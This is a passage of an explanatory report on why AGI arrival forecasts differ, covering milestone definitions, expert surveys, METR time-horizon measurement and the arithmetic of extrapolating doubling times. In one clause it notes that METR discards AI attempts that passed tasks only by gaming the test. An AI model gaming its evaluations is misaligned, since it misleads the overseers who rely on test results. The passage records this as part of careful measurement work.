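# Assumptions behind different AGI arrival dates: growth trends, paradigm shifts and technology adoption

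## What an AGI arrival date refers to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive. Some poll AI researchers, some extrapolate trends in computing power and test scores, and some run panels of people with good forecasting records. The heads of AI companies also give dates in interviews. Published dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and a few are later still.

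This spread arises partly because forecasters disagree about how AI will develop and partly because they are dating different events. A date of 2027 may refer to AI that can run the research of a single company, and a date of 2116 to machines that can do every job on earth. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement but leave much of it unexplained. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different dates. Readers need to know which event each date refers to before they can see that remaining disagreement clearly.

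### Milestones from narrow to broad

Forecasters who want a precise answer mostly avoid the term AGI on its own and instead predict when AI will reach a testable milestone. Five such milestones recur in their forecasts.

The narrowest is the *automated coder*. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say it arrives when a company building AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The choice is hypothetical, so a company can meet this definition without laying anyone off.

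A *superhuman AI researcher* meets a similar test for AI research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a much higher bar because research includes deciding which experiments are worth running, a different skill from programming them, and because the human team is stronger than the staff of any real company.

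*Top-expert-dominating AI*, which does not need a body, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

*High-level machine intelligence* is an older term, from surveys of AI researchers that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so this milestone requires capable robots as well as software.

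In the same surveys, *full automation of labor* is the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

Forecasters also use the term AGI without qualification, so readers have to check how each forecast defines it. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more strictly, as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation, with 2025 performance as the benchmark. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. A system that excelled at law, medicine and engineering but was poor at film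 editing, for example, would not qualify.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

"Arrival" is itself ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, people put it to work, and society changes as a result.

The capability may exist for some time inside one laboratory, where the only evidence is the company's own test results. Deployment shows up later, in sales, usage figures and the share of ordinary work that people delegate to AI. Transformation shows up in statistics for output, wages and employment, or in changes to how institutions work. Years can separate these events because a company may hold a model back, customers have to reorganize their work around it, and some industries need a regulator's permission first. Someone who expects the capability in 2028 and someone who expects a transformed economy in 2045 may not disagree.

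The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are capabilities inside an AI company, and the public could learn of either one long after it is achieved. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI sets a later milestone, because the system must also be on sale at a tolerable price. The institute asks its panel for the year in which more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast date also includes any delay in recognizing it.

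AI Impacts told survey respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both tasks and occupations. The survey's definition of full automation of labor would therefore be met if every occupation could be automated, even if most people still had jobs. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question does not support this reading.

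The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast how much AI will transform society, using the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised this scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. On average, the panel's experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

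The panel gives levels 9 and 10 a combined 35% chance by 2040, but its answers on AGI imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The comparison is rough, since the first figure averages individual answers and the second combines two summary figures. Still, it seems that either many of these experts believe AI could rank with agriculture without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, or they did not check one answer against the other.

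### How far the wording moves a date

The best-known example is a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2060 and 2164.

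The gap of 69 years is hard to take at face value. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the commentator Mowshowitz asked whether the researchers really expect humanity to have such machines and leave them unused for several generations. Probably no individual researcher expects that, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people. Respondents asked about full automation first had to think about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which could have led them to give later dates. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence did not, and they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues did not find a conclusive explanation for the gap. Much of it probably comes from how the questions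 were asked, so 2116 is weak evidence for any claim about how slowly AI will spread.

Survey answers change with the wording of the question, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks each timing question in two forms. It gives some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asks when it will be reached. It gives others a number of years and asks for the probability by then. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both forms. In one earlier round, respondents asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years.

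Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes fitting a continuous probability distribution to each respondent's few pairs of year and probability, and then combining the distributions. Both steps involve judgment, which matters most for distant dates. Some respondents were asked for probabilities at set numbers of years ahead, all well short of a century, so for them a midpoint in 2116 depends on the curve shape the analyst chose.

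Who is asked matters at least as much. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research organization Epoch AI, covers a different group, which it loosely describes as junior AI professionals worried about the technology's dangers. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Their midpoint is 17 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' midpoint for the same milestone. Neither group is a neutral sample, and knowing how to build AI does not make a person good at forecasting it.

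The 2023 medians are also getting old. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, and the full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought". The 2047 and 2116 figures therefore probably overstate how far away researchers now place these milestones.

Forecasters can also change the level of ability they think a milestone requires without changing its definition. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their automated-coder dates earlier in April 2026, partly because Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought the milestone needed from three years to one year. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a given success rate. At the four-month doubling time he then assumed, a threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. His median moved about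 a year and a half earlier in all, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Medians, likeliest years and conditions

Most published dates are medians, meaning the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The single most likely year is usually earlier, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late.

The most likely year in an AGI forecast can be several years earlier than the median year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 5% in 2030 and 2% in each later year. The most likely year is 2028, but the cumulative probability is only 40% by the end of 2030 and doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2035. This person could honestly summarize their forecast as either "probably around 2028" or "median 2035".

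A median also doesn't show how wide the forecast is. The researchers whose midpoint for high-level machine intelligence was 2047 gave it a 10% chance by 2027. They gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037, almost eighty years before their midpoint for it.

Many dates depend on a condition that press reports tend to omit. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The experts' median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assumes that this happens. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the year is about midway between 2050 and 2065, in the late 2050s. Readers who take the headline "experts say 2050" to mean an even chance by that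 year are off by most of a decade.

The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its November 2026 dates, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Turning such a date into an unconditional forecast requires a political judgment about how likely a slowdown is. A forecaster might give some milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 50%. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope their own condition will fail. If it does, and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, that will be weak evidence about whether their technical reasoning was sound.

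Grace and colleagues' condition, that science continues without major disruption, is looser. It clearly excludes a world war, but it is unclear whether it excludes a treaty that limits AI, and respondents may have interpreted it differently.

### Effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two technical measures come up again and again in arguments about dates.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations, so a raw count understates progress. *Effective compute* corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If a new method needs a third of the operations that the reference year's method did, a training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶. If compute grows fourfold in a year while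 algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Researchers can't measure the algorithmic gain directly, so they estimate it by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need to reach the same score, and the estimate depends on which score they choose.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* measures results instead of inputs. A single benchmark, a standard test for AI models, is useful only for a while: early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in one statistical model, which estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. In simplified form,

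expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and *a* expresses how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. Since tests overlap in the models that have taken them, Epoch AI can place two models on one scale even if they never sat the same test. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores carry meaning, and the index inherits whatever the benchmarks fail to cover.

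Models that predict future ability from inputs often use effective compute. The index is more useful for checking whether ability has grown at the expected rate. Neither measure has a built-in threshold for AGI, so the forecaster has to choose one.

### Dates current in late 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, mainly because of a new estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, his median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, had been mid-2028. The harder milestone now has an earlier date than the easier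 one had in April, so the date of a forecast matters as well as its content.

Others changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) by 2030. The same roundup has a section on the many skeptics.

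Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that AGI was two to three years away (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he spoke of three to five. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. This definition sets a demanding standard for intelligence, but it doesn't limit the system's price or require that anyone outside the laboratory can use it.

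The website Metaculus collects forecasts from the public on questions with written criteria for what counts as a yes. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for "weak" and "strong" AGI have fallen from 50 years to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

| Forecaster and time of forecast | What arrives | Date | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
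| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 | None reported | 澎湃新闻 |
| Metaculus, as of early 2026 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI under written criteria | Around 2030 | None reported | Sarma and colleagues |
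| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists; non-physical work only | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050; middle half of the forecast 2039–2065 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
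| AI researchers, fall 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, fall 2023 | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 | None stated in the question | Grace and colleagues |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and their answers here differ little from the experts'. Both groups answered about six months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, so their dates might be earlier if the institute asked again today.

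Definitions explain only some of the differences between the dates in this table. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date covers one kind of work at one kind of company, so it isn't comparable with 2116. But the institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, and its experts still gave a later median in 2026 than AI researchers did in 2023. Hassabis and the institute's experts both mean something close to general cognitive ability, yet their dates are about twenty years apart. The price limit and the need for a panel majority might explain a few of those years, but hardly all twenty.

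The remaining disagreement between forecasters depends on their beliefs about the world. They differ on whether measured AI ability will keep growing at its recent rate, and whether the compute, money and data behind that growth can keep growing too. They differ on how much AI will speed up its own research, and on whether today's methods are enough or AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a different general way of building AI. For dates that depend on use or economic change, they also differ on whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity and computers did.

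## The assumption that capabilities keep growing at the measured rate

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive by measuring how fast AI has improved, assuming it will keep improving at that rate, and calculating when it will reach a level that counts as AGI. Most people who do this now use the time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

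### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The tasks take from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check the result.

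AI models then attempt each of the same tasks several times, using software that lets them run commands and use tools. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, after looking for attempts that passed only by gaming the test.

The next step is to fit a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modeling assumptions:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

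Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the same kind of S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses in its index. METR chooses the *h* and β that best match the model's results. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part inside the outer brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

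A two-hour horizon describes how much human work an AI can replace, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

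### The doubling time since 2019

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible faster doubling time of four months in 2024.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the change left the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days, though METR reused its earlier figures for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

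The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. This made the line between them steeper, so METR's measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks it includes.

By spring the best models had exceeded the range that even the larger task set could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, although the results looked roughly on trend.

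METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

These readings aren't directly comparable, because the tasks changed between them. In February, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on the old tasks. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months is just over one doubling, which would suggest a doubling time of nearly eight months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because 27 hours on the new tasks is not the same achievement as 27 hours on the old ones.

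### From a growth rate to a date

If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to a chosen threshold and solving for *t* gives

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives the number of doublings left, 2.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months.

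| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months, September 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, fall 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months, spring 2029 | 55 months, mid-2031 |

The two growth rates come from different task sets. The 3.6-month rate and the 27-hour starting point both come from the November 2026 report, while the seven-month rate comes from the original tasks. The last column is best read as a hypothetical in which growth continues from today's level at its old, slower pace.

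An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon today is 13.5 hours rather than 27, every date is one doubling time later (3.6 or seven months). If the true doubling time is twice as long, every wait is also twice as long.

These are dates for an AI reaching a certain horizon on tasks like METR's. To turn one of them into a date for AGI, a forecaster needs three premises:

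- The time horizon will keep growing at its past rate.
- The time horizon tracks the ability that AGI requires.
- Some finite time horizon amounts to AGI.

### Which past rate to continue

The evidence for steady growth is fairly good. METR compared several curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has seen no sign of growth leveling off. That doesn't rule out a plateau, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Whether a ceiling is near depends on what drives the growth, above all rising compute.

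Forecasters who accept that growth will continue still have to choose which past period to extrapolate from. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives three estimates of the doubling time on the same chart: about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

The argument for using the long-run rate is that it is based on more models and has held through several changes in how companies build AI. A short period includes only a few leading models, so one unusually good release can shift the estimated rate. An analyst can also get a faster or slower rate by choosing a different starting year.

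The argument for using the recent rate is that training changed around 2024, when companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend and found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It did not find the same speedup on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose setup reinforcement learning has not focused on, though it had little early data for that benchmark.

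This explanation also implies that the boost could be temporary. Spending on reinforcement learning started from a small base, so companies could multiply it quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

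Horizons have clearly grown faster than the seven-month rate since early 2025. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At seven months per doubling, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but it reached 27 hours. Although the change of tasks also makes this comparison less certain, the fourfold gap is larger than the twofold error that METR usually allows for.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes uncertainty about which of the two rates to use. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a few in case the recent trend was the right one. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra then raised the year-end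 forecast to over 100 hours. The November estimate for public models is much closer to the January forecast, but harder tasks may be lowering it, so it is still unclear which forecast was better.

The choice of rate matters more the further away the threshold is. Each doubling takes 3.4 months longer at the long-run rate than at the recent one. This delays a horizon of one work month by about nine months and a horizon of one work year by 21 months, and every further tenfold rise in the threshold adds another 11 months. For a threshold a year or so away, the recent rate seems the better guess because nothing has interrupted it yet. Over five years, the long-run rate has more in its favor because it averages over fast and slow periods, and the forecast will probably cover both.

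### A growth rate that itself rises

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the line bends upward, and forecasters call the growth superexponential.

Suppose the next doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of its predecessor. Then *n* doublings take

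*D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*) months.

With *D* at 3.6 months and each doubling 10% shorter than the last (*r* = 0.9), the horizon reaches a work year in about 17 months instead of 22. The total time stays below 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months for any *n*, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by late 2029. If each doubling is 20% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 18 months. If each is 10% longer, the horizon takes 29 months to reach a work year and never becomes infinite.

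In the curve-fitting method, an AI's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. An AI that matched skilled people at tasks of every length would have no such point, so its horizon would be infinite. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits by one of its main developers, accepts this as a good argument that growth must become superexponential at some stage before AGI. The argument doesn't show when that will start or how abrupt the change will be. According to the same note, changing the parameter for this in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

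The data so far don't settle whether growth is steadily accelerating or sped up once, around 2024, and has since continued at a constant rate. Doubling times of seven months, then four, then 3.6 fit both equally well. The latest drop could easily be noise, since 3.6 months is about 110 days and METR's confidence interval for the January figure ran from 107 to 161 days. A forecaster who expects doubling times to keep falling needs a reason beyond the trend itself. The usual reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded for one company.

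### Success half the time

METR uses the 50% horizon because it is the easiest point on the curve to estimate. It may seem a poor guide to useful ability, since a worker who failed half of their assignments would not keep the job. Horizons are far shorter at 80% success. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays a forecast date by a roughly fixed amount. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, or about 2.5 doublings, which means a delay of about nine months at the recent rate or 17 at the long-run rate.

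Some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth automating. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 98% gives a horizon of just over a minute, but this estimate is unreliable because the curve fits poorly at its ends. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, more than its whole 2026 set, and almost none of them could contain errors.

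The curve also distorts the 50% horizon. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve, so a model that improves on those tasks can end up with a lower 50% horizon, the headline number. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

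### Human times that nobody measured

The horizon's accuracy depends on the human times used to calculate it, and these are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

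METR calculated that 80% of its task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Random errors of this size do not fully cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. In its March analysis, METR thought a correction might lower those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

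A 30% cut in the measured time horizon delays a forecast by only half a doubling, or about two months at the recent rate, and even a 60% cut delays it by under five months. An error that distorts the growth rate would do more damage. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

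METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the easy ones, which would bias the doubling time. This is still untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

The extrapolation formula also treats going from three minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to five hours as equal progress, because both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so the first jump was much easier than the second. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, and the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may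 reflect how little difficulty increased over that range. Outside it, difficulty did rise almost evenly with the logarithm of human time, so this problem should matter less for extrapolations from more recent models.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this worry further. It argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so a claim that AI is "improving exponentially" describes the measure and may misdescribe the ability. This is correct, but it is a weaker objection to forecasts of a concrete event, such as an AI completing month-long software projects, than to claims about intelligence in general.

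### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly programming and related research, while AGI as usually defined covers much more. METR has also applied its method to benchmarks for mathematics, scientific reasoning, computer use, robotics and self-driving. Horizons in these fields generally grew at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling, but their lengths differed widely. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for computer work that depends on reading a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

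If every field improves at the same rate, a field that is 40 to 100 times behind needs 5.3 to 6.6 doublings to reach the leading field's current level. That would take 19 to 24 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or three to four years if each takes seven months. A date for "most or all cognitive work" must allow for the slowest field in that definition, so the software trend alone gives a date that is too early.

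Even within software, the length of a task is an imperfect guide to whether AI can do it. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should reflect the hours it takes, but it did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR does not explain this result in its note on the method's limits.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Ordinary work often depends on conversations, unwritten preferences and knowledge of what colleagues have already tried. METR therefore compares its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. In its original study, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. In a follow-up, success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead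 of running automatic checks.

The way companies train AI may widen this difference. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. A benchmark made of such tasks tests AI on the kind of work it has been trained on most, and it will overstate performance on other work unless its tasks are more realistic than the training tasks. METR considers that level of realism hard to achieve.

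The November tests included a few tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

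Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that asking them to review and revise their output would not have helped much.

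This is one small organization with demanding standards, and a single round of tests can't show whether the shortfall is shrinking. But it does show that two models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ widely at real work, which is a problem for any forecast that extrapolates the scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the assumption more seriously, using data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If that ratio stayed fixed, it would delay a predicted AGI date by about five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much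 more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, the 3.6-month doubling time does not apply to real work.

One reason for caution about these ratios is that Naam compared the company data with horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not with METR's own measurements of those models. Critics have also pointed out that some of the tasks people assign at work may be impossible, which would greatly affect an 80% threshold. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach it. Still, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. This gap seems to be the most serious objection to extrapolating the time horizon, and a longer series of company data would do more to resolve it than refining the benchmark again.

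### Whether a finite horizon is enough

If AGI requires an infinite horizon, steady exponential growth never reaches it. Forecasters who use the formula therefore have to choose a finite threshold, with little to guide them. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder, which he lowered in April, is a judgment about software work rather than a measurement.

Cotra gives a reason to think that a modest threshold might be enough. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project divides fairly well, and companies always break up projects that take years of work. Very long tasks may therefore be bundles of shorter ones. If so, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on software projects of any size, with some agents managing the project and assigning pieces to the rest.

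Going from 27 hours to 80 hours takes only 1.6 doublings, or less than six months at the recent rate. But "consistently" means succeeding more than 50% of the time. Adding the nine months that separated GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons moves the date from spring 2027 to early 2028.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. However, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team, which could partly make up for this.

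An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee completely, or it might need regular feedback from a manager to finish a three-year project. METR's tasks can't distinguish between these cases because they involve no collaboration or conversation with a person. Under most definitions, only the first case would be AGI.

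## Whether compute, money and data can keep growing

The time horizon of AI models has grown exponentially, and so have the resources used to develop them. AI companies have trained each generation of models with several times the compute of the last, at several times the cost and with a larger research staff. No physical resource can keep growing that fast indefinitely, so anyone who extends a capability trend to 2030 is also forecasting chip production, electricity supply and investment.

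### Training compute

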